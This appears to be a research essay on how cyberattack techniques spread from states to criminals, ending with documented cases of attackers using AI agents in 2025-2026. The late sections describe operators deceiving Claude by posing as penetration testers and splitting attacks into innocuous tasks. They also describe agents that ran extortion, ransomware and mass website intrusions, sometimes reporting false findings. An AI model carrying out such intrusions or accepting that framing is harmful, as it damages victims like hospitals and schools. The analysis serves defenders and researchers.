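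The 100,000-fold increase needs more caution because it is the top of a very wide range, and growth from one or two attacks easily produces large multiples. The study also switched from counting downloads of malicious files to counting antivirus detections once a flaw was disclosed. It could not detect attacks through websites and missed many that used infected documents. It also missed 24 of the 31 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had already identified.

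It also did not identify the attackers, so some of the growth may have come from those who were already using the exploits, who have a reason to hurry once they expect a patch. In 2011, the attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent their exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before its disclosure. But increases of many thousandfold are hard to explain unless new attackers joined in.

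### Why time-to-exploit is negative

Mandiant has published averages for time-to-exploit since 2018. Information Security Buzz reports the earlier figures and Help Net Security the last two.

| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The average time from patch to exploitation can fall even if nobody gets faster at copying published flaws, because a flaw exploited before its patch counts as a negative number. Suppose that attackers exploit five flaws 20 days before the patch and five 20 days after it, so the average is zero. If they exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three 20 days after it the next year, the average falls to −8 days.

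Something similar happened in Mandiant's data, where the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days rose from 62% in 2021–2022 to 70% in 2023, which helped pull the average down. A few long campaigns can also have a large effect on the average. Google counted 127 flaws as exploited in 2025. In a sample of that size, finding that three flaws had each been under attack for 312 days before the patch would lower the average by about seven days.

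Zero-days are mostly the work of sophisticated actors. Google attributed more zero-days in 2025 to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Some criminals use them too. A suspected member of the FIN11 family of criminal groups exploited Oracle's business software as early as August 2025, before a patch existed, so it was not copying a published fix. It sent extortion emails the next month.

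The negative average therefore doesn't show that commodity actors are copying faster. It doesn't show that attackers exploit a typical flaw a week before its patch either, though Czarniak (2026) reads Mandiant's figure roughly that way in *Demystifying AI Exploits*. Better detection may also explain part of the fall, because defenders now catch zero-day attacks they would once have missed.

Flaws first exploited after a patch are more informative. Mandiant counted 41 of these in 2023. Attackers exploited 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. In earlier years at least a quarter had taken more than six months, but in 2023 only two flaws did. This suggests that attackers are getting faster, although 12% of 41 is only five flaws, and the figures still cover only the first attack on each flaw, regardless of who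 carried it out.

In a 2026 case, an AI research agent made by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which companies use for remote access. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven days. Some of the attacks installed cryptocurrency miners, which suggests that at least one group was after money. If that group was a commodity actor, the flaw reached commodity use within a week of disclosure.

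Attackers were even faster with OpenEMR, free software for medical records. VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November 2026 and put deliberately vulnerable copies of the software online to watch for attacks, which began the next day. In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) counted more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days. They came from only 12 internet addresses, so the number of attackers may have been small.

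Google's figures for 2026 show that attackers are exploiting more flaws after a patch is released. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11, so flaws first exploited after a patch nearly tripled, from about 2.5 a month to seven. Because these flaws have positive times-to-exploit, more of them could raise Mandiant's average again even as ordinary attackers become more active.

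### A constant share of twice as many flaws

By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software flaws registered that year, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reported the count on the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

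A constant share means that the number of exploited flaws has doubled too:

| Period | Recorded flaws | Exploited, at 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,150 | About 670 |
| 2026, to 13 November | 100,222 | About 1,400 |
| All of 2026, if the average pace continues | About 115,000 | About 1,600 |

Before the end of the year, defenders therefore already have roughly 730 more exploited flaws to deal with than in 2025, and they have to pick these out from twice as many other flaws.

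The calculation is approximate, partly because attackers may not exploit a flaw recorded in November until the following year. Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks exploitation, advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. More organisations can now register flaws, so the total has grown partly through better record-keeping. If so, a constant share means that attackers are exploiting a larger proportion of the flaws that would have been registered anyway.

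Lists of exploited flaws are also incomplete. None of the OpenEMR flaws was in the US government's catalogue when VulnCheck reported the attacks. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, far fewer than the table implies, but its monthly average had also risen by about 70% from 2025.

Attackers do not seem especially drawn to flaws discovered by AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited about 1% of them. A VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

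Attackers leave almost 99% of recorded flaws unused, so most attackers are not short of flaws to exploit. Many flaws are in obscure products or give an attacker little, and others take too much work to exploit. An AI model that turned patches into reliable exploits would reduce that work, and could raise both the number and the share of flaws that attackers exploit.

### Tools made for authorised testing

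Organisations hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report what they find. Metasploit, a free tool first released in 2003, collects exploits in a common format so that testers don't have to write their own. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, is mainly for use after a tester has broken in. Its Beacon program gives the tester remote control of a computer and imitates real attackers' methods.

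Criminals have used both, but the evidence on Cobalt Strike is better. Its sellers vetted buyers, but attackers obtained stolen and cracked copies. Proofpoint reported in 2021 that well-resourced criminal or state groups were behind two thirds of the Cobalt Strike campaigns it identified from 2016 to 2018. From 2019 onwards, it could link only 15% to any known group. This is consistent with the tool spreading to many ordinary attackers, although unidentified attackers may still be skilled. Conti's leaked training documents also covered Cobalt Strike.

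In 2021 Beacon appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations. By 2025 its share had fallen to 2%, and it was no longer the malware Mandiant saw most often, as it had been for five years. Defenders had become better at recognising it. Its seller, Fortra, and Microsoft had obtained a US court order in 2023 against servers running cracked copies, and police had nearly 600 such servers taken offline in 2024. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed to the fall, and attackers can also switch to free alternatives such as Sliver. A widespread tool can therefore become rare again, but attackers may have kept the skills they learned with it.

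Since 2025, developers have also released testing tools in which an AI model chooses and runs the steps. HexStrike AI, released for free in the summer of 2025, connects language models to more than 150 existing security tools. Check Point reported that within days of Citrix announcing new flaws in its network equipment that August, criminals on underground forums were discussing how to exploit them with HexStrike AI. Some claimed to have succeeded, though claims on such forums are weak evidence.

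Villager, a similar tool from a Chinese developer called Cyberspike, had more than 10,000 downloads in its first two months. The security company Straiker warned that attackers could widely adopt it, as they did Cobalt Strike. But download counts do not show who is using a tool or whether their attacks work. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Criminals became interested in these tools much sooner after their release than most of them adopted Cobalt Strike, but there is far less evidence of how much the tools helped them.

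### The dispute over publication

Security researchers have long argued about full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw's details, which may happen before a patch exists. Its supporters say software makers fix flaws faster under public pressure. Makers often have time to act before disclosure. A study that Bilge and Dumitras cite found that 80% of the flaws from 2007 had been discovered more than 30 days before disclosure.

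Most people on both sides of the debate agree that disclosing flaws leads to more attacks. They disagree about whether faster patching makes up for those attacks, and early research did not settle the question. One study concluded that disclosure improved security, while another found no strong evidence that it did. Two game-theory studies reached opposite conclusions about whether patches would immediately follow disclosure.

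Bilge and Dumitras compared attacks before and after each flaw became public, but could not observe what would have happened if it had stayed secret. The increase they measured therefore doesn't show how much harm full disclosure causes. Mitra and Ransbotham compared full disclosure with private reporting, which is closer to the choice that people who find flaws actually face. They found that full disclosure brought attacks forward but left their total about the same.

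Disclosure also changes who gets hurt. It helps the few targets of a secret attack, who can then look for it and install a fix. It makes the exploit less valuable to its owner, and some zero-day sellers are paid in instalments that stop if a patch appears. But disclosure exposes people who are slow to patch to attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves.

Publishing working exploits and testing tools is harder to justify than announcing a flaw, because defenders can install a patch without them. Still, an exploit lets defenders check whether a patch works and whether their systems would detect an attack. VulnCheck's researchers use public exploits to write detection rules. Organisations that couldn't write an exploit themselves gain the most from published ones. A routine test could have shown South Staffordshire Water that it was still vulnerable to ZeroLogon.

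Security-testing tools save attackers the same work they save defenders. Attack groups that use the same tool are also harder to tell apart. Defenders benefit only if they run the tests and fix what they find, and an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't done so.

Mandiant found no consistent link in its 2023 data between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Some exploits are difficult to use, and some flaws are not worth attacking. The finding challenges critics of publication, but it doesn't measure attackers' skill, so published code may still bring in people who could not have written it.

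Researchers can compromise by giving the maker time to prepare a patch and then withholding the exploit code while users install the patch. A few weeks' delay protects only those who patch in that time. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) reports that agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the first two years after disclosure. Withholding exploit code will also achieve less if attackers can use AI to write their own from the patch.

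## Techniques that stayed rare, and why

Criminals eventually obtained exploits that spies had used first, even those in the iPhone toolkit Coruna. Other advanced techniques have spread to ordinary attackers late, only partly or not at all, although skilled groups have used them for years. These include sabotaging industrial machinery, tampering with software before it reaches customers, and hiding malware in computers' startup firmware.

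### Industrial sabotage

Power stations, factories and waterworks depend on industrial control systems, the computers that open valves and set the speed of machines. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, used such a system to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* describes two attacks, one on the centrifuges' pressure and one on their rotor speed. The machines failed at seemingly random times, so many of the plant's scientists thought they had caused the faults, and some lost their jobs. That detail comes from Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview with a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies how states build hacking forces.

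There seems to be no public record of a criminal group doing anything comparable in the 16 years since. The technique is rare even among states. In 2022 the security company Dragos described PIPEDREAM as only the seventh known piece of malware able to affect industrial control systems, according to Security Management's *ICS 2022 in Review*. It was the first that attackers could reuse across different industries.

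Cruder attacks on industrial systems have spread further. Dragos (2025) called these systems a mainstream target and found that even advanced operations were using unsophisticated methods against them. But some attackers who appear to be amateurs may have had help from states. Security Management's *Connecting the Dots* reports that since 2022 Dragos had seen six hacktivist groups overlap with three state groups, sharing infrastructure and intelligence for attacks on industrial systems.

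Criminals can also stop an industrial plant without knowing how its machinery works. In 2021 a ransomware gang got into the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American east coast. The gang never reached the controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. According to Dragos (2026), the number of ransomware groups with reach into industrial environments rose by 49%. As far as anyone knows, however, sabotage in the style of Stuxnet has not spread to criminals.

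### Supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a product or service to reach its customers. In 2019, Russian intelligence officers broke into SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. They hid a backdoor in an update that up to 18,000 customers installed in 2020. They used it to go deeper into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies, and nobody noticed until December 2020.

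Sandworm, the Russian military group, was much less selective in 2017, when it spread the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya looked like ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their files. It caused billions of dollars of damage around the world, some of it in Russia.

Criminals have taken up the general idea. In 2018 someone gained control of event-stream, a free package of code that many programmers used, and added instructions to steal from a particular bitcoin wallet. This happened before the SolarWinds operation, so the thief can't have learned the idea from it. In 2021 an affiliate of the REvil ransomware service exploited a flaw in Kaseya's remote management software and locked the computers of up to 1,500 businesses. The November 2026 attack through Optimizely's website-testing tool worked in a similar way.

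Supply-chain attacks have spread only partly. States are still the main attackers who spend more than a year inside a software company and then ignore almost all of its customers. A criminal with access to 18,000 organisations has little reason to leave most of them alone, because any of them might pay.

### Malware that starts before Windows

Firmware is software, stored on a chip in the computer, that starts the machine before Windows loads. Malware on that chip survives reinstalling Windows and even replacing the hard disk. In September 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, the first malware for modern firmware found in a real attack, and attributed it to the Russian group APT28. The Italian spyware company Hacking Team had already owned a similar tool, whose code leaked in 2015. The best-known attackers to reuse that code were spying on diplomats and charities. Criminals did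 not rush to adopt it as they did the Flash exploits from the same leak.

In October 2022 a seller on criminal forums offered BlackLotus for $5,000. Like LoJax, this malware starts before Windows, and it could get past Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent this, on a fully updated Windows 11 computer. If LoJax and BlackLotus count as the same technique, that technique took about four years to reach the criminal market. But BlackLotus is easier to remove because it sits on the disk, not on the firmware chip. Malware on the chip has hardly spread to criminals.

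A product on sale may also have few buyers. By March 2023, ESET had found only a few samples of BlackLotus and concluded that not many attackers were using it yet. Its source code leaked that July, but no large wave of attacks seems to have followed.

### Skill that is hard to write down

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that cyber weapons like Stuxnet are so complex to build that they slightly increase the power of the strong over the weak. He also argued that defence is more feasible than people think. He was disputing the view of many American officials and analysts that the internet helps weak countries and small groups against strong ones.

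Part of that complexity comes from skills that are hard to teach. Smeets told Hear This Idea that people are the most important part of a military hacking force and exploits perhaps the least important, because most operations use flaws that are already public. Some of the best hackers taught themselves as children or learned at hacker camps, and armed forces have trouble turning that kind of learning into a curriculum. Some forces thought six weeks of training would be enough, while others found that it takes at least a year.

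Attacking industrial machinery also takes engineers who understand it. Sandworm has become better at attacking Ukraine's power grid with practice, but still failed in at least one attempt after the 2022 invasion. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* says that the most consequential attackers of 2025 stood out for their patience and their understanding of industrial processes rather than for new malware.

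AI agents probably lower this barrier more than they lower any other. A model has been trained on more engineering manuals than any criminal will read, and an agent can practise on simulated networks for as long as someone pays to run it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an intruder's AI tool identified an industrial interface at a Mexican water utility without being told to look for one, though its attempts to log in failed.

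It is less clear that a beginner could use such help. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, argues that moderately skilled groups gain the most from AI because they can check what it produces, whereas beginners often miss its mistakes. Beginners may gain more as agents get better at testing their own work. A controlled trial could settle this. Researchers would ask people with no industrial training to attack a realistic test plant, some with an agent and some without, and compare both groups with experienced engineers.

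### Preparation that works only once

Lindsay and his critic Lucas Kello debated the cost of Stuxnet in *A Cyber Disagreement*, published in the political science journal International Security. Lindsay notes that the Bush administration reportedly approved $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but it left out the staff, equipment and experience that the intelligence agencies already had.

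Much of the work applied only to Natanz. The attackers mapped the plant, then tested the malware on a copy of part of it that they built with centrifuges from Libya's abandoned nuclear programme. States still prepare in this way. Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports that one group spent 2025 mapping control loops across American infrastructure. A control loop consists of a machine, the sensors that measure it and the controller that adjusts it.

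Smeets compares the problem to stealing a handbag from a car. Anyone with a hammer can steal one if any car parked on a quiet street will do. Stealing the bag from one particular car at 2 pm, while somebody is driving it, requires a great deal of planning, and criminals can nearly always choose a parked car instead.

Skilled labour has been scarce, so attackers have had to choose between careful attacks on a few valuable targets and generic attacks on thousands. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) predicts that agents will remove this constraint. An agent could study each victim separately at little extra cost, and a campaign could stay profitable even if most of its attempts failed.

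This argument is convincing for office networks, where an agent can read the documents and try things out. It is weaker for industrial sabotage, because an attacker also needs to know how a physical machine will react, and a mistake may reveal the intrusion. A good simulation might replace the test plant, but someone has to collect accurate data about the real plant. Zhuo and colleagues also assume an attacker who is technically sophisticated and mainly short of labour. Their argument would be much better supported if one small group successfully attacked many differently built plants within a few months, tailoring its methods to each.

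### The work-averse attacker

Some techniques stay rare because ordinary attackers can make money without them. In the model by Allodi and colleagues, an attacker with a working exploit should wait for a time T* before paying for another:

T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ′ − θ) × N]

C is the cost of the new exploit and r is the income from each infected machine, so C/r is the number of infections needed to recover that cost. An exploit that costs $10,000 and earns $2 per machine, for example, has to infect 5,000 machines to break even. N is the total number of machines, and θ and θ′ are the shares the attacker can reach without and with the new exploit. λ is the rate of patching, and δ measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later. The formula applies when the expression in square brackets is at least 1.

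In the model, mass attackers wait longer to develop an exploit that costs more, and less time if it gives them access to many new machines. A second exploit for the same version of a program gives them access to no new machines, so the model predicts that they will rarely develop one. It also predicts that they will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on Symantec records from more than a million computers, covering up to three years for each. Each observation described a pair of attacks and the time between them. If the second attack came less than about 800 days after the first, it was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, similarly found that an exploit lasts two years before another replaces it. Attackers also mostly used one exploit per software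 version. The clearest exception was the pair of near-identical Internet Explorer exploits, because copying takes almost no effort.

The evidence supports the model but doesn't prove it. Results for server software were mixed, and the regression explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The records can't show which attacks came from the same person. They also date from 2013 or earlier, when far fewer programs updated automatically.

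An AI agent would reduce C. If C fell to zero, the model's attacker could use any flaw at any time, which is what much security advice already assumes. Repeating the study with current data would show how far C has fallen. If it has fallen, the 800 days should have shrunk, and attackers should be using several exploits against the same version of a program. Attackers still ignore nearly all recorded flaws, so C can't have fallen close to zero for most of them.

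### Attacks that don't pay

A criminal who wrecks a centrifuge earns nothing from it. Threatening to wreck one might bring in money, but locking the company's office computers does too and takes much less work. Firmware malware also offers ransomware gangs little, because its main advantage is that it can stay hidden for years, and they have to reveal themselves to get paid.

Lindsay extends this argument to political violence. He writes that box cutters became deadly on 11 September 2001 because terrorists wanted to kill people, and that explaining this doesn't require a theory of box-cutter warfare. Most people who could cause harm with everyday objects don't, because they would gain nothing. *The Myth of Cyberwar* (Gartzke, 2013) likewise describes the internet as a poor substitute for physical force when one state wants to coerce or conquer another.

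Kello replied that the aircraft, not the knives, caused the deaths, and that cyberattacks had already done far more damage than a knife could. He thought the lack of catastrophic attacks might reflect fear of retaliation, much as the lack of nuclear attacks does. He also argued that people outside governments can do serious harm, citing the 2007 attacks in Estonia, which disrupted banks and government services and set off a diplomatic crisis. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) found that such operations can have considerable strategic value for states.

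Kello's examples involve states or political activists, so they do little to weaken the argument about profit-seeking criminals. But they show that lack of profit does not deter people who want to cause damage for its own sake. Such people may so far have lacked the skill, so an AI agent could make the most difference to them.

Agents don't create a motive by themselves, but they can make a small return worthwhile by cutting costs, and they can find value in things that criminals used to ignore. Smeets worries that extortionists now use AI to work out what is in gigabytes of stolen files, even in a language they don't speak. Motives can also change for reasons unrelated to hacking skill, as they did when people started keeping cryptocurrency on their phones. Two early signs of such a change in industry would be ransom demands that threaten machinery and brokers charging more for access to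 a plant's controls than for access to its offices.

### Weapons that stop working

Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyber weapons can do harm only for a limited time, and that this favours great powers. A group that spends years on one exploit may lose it when the software's maker patches the flaw, and only rich organisations can keep replacing the exploits they lose. Surprise also wears off. If Iran's centrifuges started failing mysteriously today, its scientists would immediately suspect a cyberattack.

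In *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, Hall and Rowe address the claim that a cyberweapon works only once. Such a weapon keeps working until the target detects the attack, finds the flaw, analyses the weapon, and creates and installs a fix, which can take a long time. RAND's 6.9-year average lifespan for zero-days comes from Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, although Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset was small and may not be typical. An unnoticed exploit can last for years, but Smeets's argument is strongest once a well-defended target has caught it.

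Ordinary attackers don't need to attack well-defended targets. *The End of Anarchy?* (Kuki, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that exploited flaws in internet-connected devices from 2008 to 2024. Attacks on new, well-protected devices declined fairly quickly, but attacks on older ones often continued until the device reached the end of its life. The BlackLotus malware went on sale nine months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it exploited, but it still worked because computers accepted old copies of the faulty startup files.

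Cost and lack of profit are a better explanation than the short life of exploits for why criminals rarely attack industrial machinery, since many of these systems cannot be updated at all. The short life of exploits matters more for an attacker who needs to get into one particular, well-maintained network.

For that attacker, losing an exploit would be less serious if an agent could quickly write a replacement. But defenders can also use agents to detect attacks and prepare patches, which would shorten the time that every exploit works. The key measure is how long a group takes to return with a new exploit after a patch stops its old one. If less skilled groups start returning within days, as only the best-funded could before, this barrier will have mostly disappeared.

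## Attackers' use of AI agents in 2025 and 2026

AI agents may lower several of the barriers that have kept techniques rare, and attackers have used agents since at least the summer of 2025. Some attackers ask an AI model for advice, for example about a flaw or the wording of a phishing email. Others have it write tools such as malware. In a live operation, the model runs commands on a victim's network. Only live operations need an agent, and they replace more human skill than the other two uses.

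### Criminals came first

The first documented cases of attackers using AI are all criminal, although spies have often had new exploits before criminals did. In January 2023, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums had posted code they wrote with ChatGPT in December 2022, within a month of its release. One of them said it was the first script he had ever made.

The first public evidence of state-linked hackers using AI came in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models to do research, translate text and write simple scripts. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that an Iranian group had used ChatGPT to develop malware for Android phones.

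| Use of AI | First documented criminal case | First documented state case | Lag from state to criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | December 2022 | By February 2024 | About −14 months |
| Writing tools | December 2022 | By February 2024 for scripts, by October 2024 for malware | −14 to −22 months |
| Running live operations | July 2025 | September 2025 | About −2 months |

The negative lags are rough. The first two rows share a criminal date because the forum posts mix advice with code. The state dates for those rows are disclosure dates, so the groups must have started earlier. State use is also harder to observe, because spies don't discuss their methods on forums as criminals do, and the companies that publish most of these cases can't see a state agency running an open-weight model on its own computers.

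The live-operations row depends on what counts as an agent. In July 2025 Ukraine's CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG, malware from the Russian group APT28 that queries a language model for commands to run on an infected computer. If LAMEHUG counts, a state and a criminal first used agents in live operations in the same month. But CSIS notes that LAMEHUG's prompts were written in advance, so the malware did not adapt them to what it found. The security company CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness.

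States had no head start because a public model reaches everyone on the same day. The remaining delay is the time from a model's release to its misuse. This was about three weeks for code written with ChatGPT and about two months for live operations, counting from the full release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in May 2025.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

In July 2025 Anthropic stopped a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The attacker threatened to publish the data but did not encrypt anything. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000.

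Claude Code searched for ways into victims' networks, collected passwords and helped the attacker move through the networks. It also chose which files to take, read victims' financial records to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes. The attacker had given it standing instructions and seems to have worked alone. The attacker therefore delegated some of the judgement as well as the technical work, including work that a ransomware group might otherwise give to a negotiator.

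Anthropic published the case on 27 August 2025, eleven weeks before it disclosed the first comparable state campaign. The case may not have been commodity use, because Anthropic called the criminal sophisticated, though the tools were a commercial product and ordinary hacking software. If the attacker could have developed new techniques without help, the first clear commodity case may be a ransomware attack from June 2026, and the diffusion lag would be about nine months instead of minus two months.

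### GTG-1002, the state-linked campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the group's campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

The group's operators persuaded Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. According to Guru and colleagues, the operators ran Claude Code on a computer set up for penetration testing and connected it to open-source testing tools that it could run itself.

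Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from scanning to exploitation or to decide what to steal. They also had to catch Claude's mistakes, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released no technical traces that other defenders could look for. The 80% to 90% figure is therefore one company's estimate, and it depends on how one counts the work. If a person makes five decisions and a model runs a thousand commands, the person has taken very few of the actions, but those five decisions may determine whether the attack succeeds.

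GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 in Anthropic's later study of banned accounts, even though its list of 30 techniques was ordinary and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to the scaffold.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The study, which Anthropic published in June 2026, also shows how attackers' use of Claude changed between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

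Guru and colleagues add the three parts of the score (threat, model contribution and impact) because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. An attacker who writes working malware but has no known victim would then count as harmless, as would a beginner who stumbles on a self-spreading exploit and doesn't intend to use it. The drawback of adding is that the score does not predict whether an attack will work.

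Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks:

| What the account used the model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Developing malware was therefore about ten times as common as lateral movement, even though 80% of the accounts used Claude Code. Most attackers seem to have used the agent to write code rather than to operate inside a victim's network.

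The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. The finding is partly circular, because their scoring gives lateral movement and similar activities extra weight.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. The number of techniques an account used had a similarly weak correlation (r = 0.27).

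The way Anthropic selected the accounts may make the link with skill look weaker than it is among attackers in general. If its investigators focus on people who seem either very skilled or very dangerous, they will leave out accounts that are both unskilled and harmless.

The rise from 33% to 56% also has several possible causes. Claude improved during the year, so the same request could have produced a more dangerous result in the second half. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but argue that attackers' behaviour changed too. Searching for accounts on a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing tools and other resources for attacks fell by 12%. These shifts fit that argument, but they look small beside the jump in scores, and the typical number of techniques hardly changed.

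The study is good evidence that some attackers were moving from preparation to live operations by early 2026. It is weaker evidence of how many were doing so, because it leaves out attackers who used other companies' models or escaped detection. Anthropic changed its safeguards in response to the findings.

### JADEPUFFER: ransomware with a lost key

The cloud security company Sysdig investigated an attack from late June 2026 that it considers the first ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. Clark (2026) calls the operator JADEPUFFER. The agent first exploited a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, on a server open to the internet. From there it attacked the real target, a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note.

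Clark's evidence includes comments in the attacker's code that explained each step and ranked databases by value. People rarely annotate code they intend to use once, whereas language models routinely do. The comments alone show only that a model wrote the code, not that a model ran it, since a person could have pasted it in.

The timing is harder to explain that way. After one login failed, the attacker diagnosed the problem and sent a corrected 15-line program 31 seconds later. Clark's team counted more than 600 distinct sets of commands in a short period. They also saw the attacker act on plain-English text on the target, which a simple scanning program would not have understood.

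A person still did several important parts of the attack. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a human chose the victim, set up the servers behind the attack and pointed the agent at its target. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it had not found during the attack. Somebody had probably obtained the password in an earlier break-in, so the agent did not have to do one of the harder parts of the job.

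The extortion failed. The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in programmers' documentation. The address also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark could not tell whether the model had made up the address or the operator had supplied it. The agent's claim to have copied the data before deleting it is unverified.

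Clark concluded that anyone who could pay to run an agent could now run ransomware. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel was less impressed. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he points out that a person directed the model and says the lost key and missing payment details look like the work of an amateur.

Both can be right. An amateur with an agent destroyed a production database, which would have taken more skill a few years earlier. But the amateur could not run a working extortion business, because nobody checked whether the victim could pay and get anything back. The distinction makes little difference to the victim, but it matters for the spread of ransomware because criminals copy methods that make money.

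### 3AM and the schools

Affiliates of the ransomware service 3AM are a clearer example of commodity actors, because they use ransomware that somebody else made. In September 2026, one affiliate broke into a British school and then reached other schools by linking their separate networks. The security company Bitdefender investigated the attack, and *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) describes it as a hybrid of human and AI work.

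Apart from the ransomware, the attacker mostly used tools that come with Windows, plus a few public hacking tools. Baciu suspected that a language model was involved, partly because of the mistakes. One command tried to reach the school's backup software in a way that contradicted the manual, as if written from memory.

The rest of the evidence is the timing of the commands. In nine cases where a command failed, the attacker sent a new version 40 to 101 seconds later, whether it changed a single word or was a complete rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this as a person choosing each task and a model handling the retries.

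This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for an agent is weaker than in the Sysdig investigation. Baciu says he cannot rule out that someone copied error messages into a chatbot and pasted the answers back, which forty seconds is long enough to do. He also could not identify the model. If the attacker was copying and pasting, the incident belongs under advice and tool-writing, although the schools would have suffered the same attack.

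The division of labour gives ransomware affiliates help where they have lacked skill. Many who rented LockBit never reached a negotiation, and much of the difficulty was in moving through a victim's network. One wrong setting can stop two school networks from trusting each other, for example, and a model that reads the error and tries again can greatly reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

### The October wave

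On 25 September 2026 an attacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites. Over the next few weeks the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation. The attacker used DeepSeek models with Claude Code and spent about $5,000 on them.

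People did less in this case than in any of the others. According to Forlini, the attacker had nothing more to do after launching the agents, so the human work was limited to choosing the targets or the rule for finding them, building or obtaining the scaffold, and paying the costs.

The agents succeeded about 8% of the time, at a model cost of roughly $50 per company. Access brokers were charging about nine times as much in early 2026, an average of $439 for a way into a network. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because the $50 leaves out the attacker's own time and equipment, and getting into a website can be much less useful than the access that ransomware groups buy. Even so, an attacker who can tolerate failing 11 times out of 12 doesn't need to be good at choosing victims.

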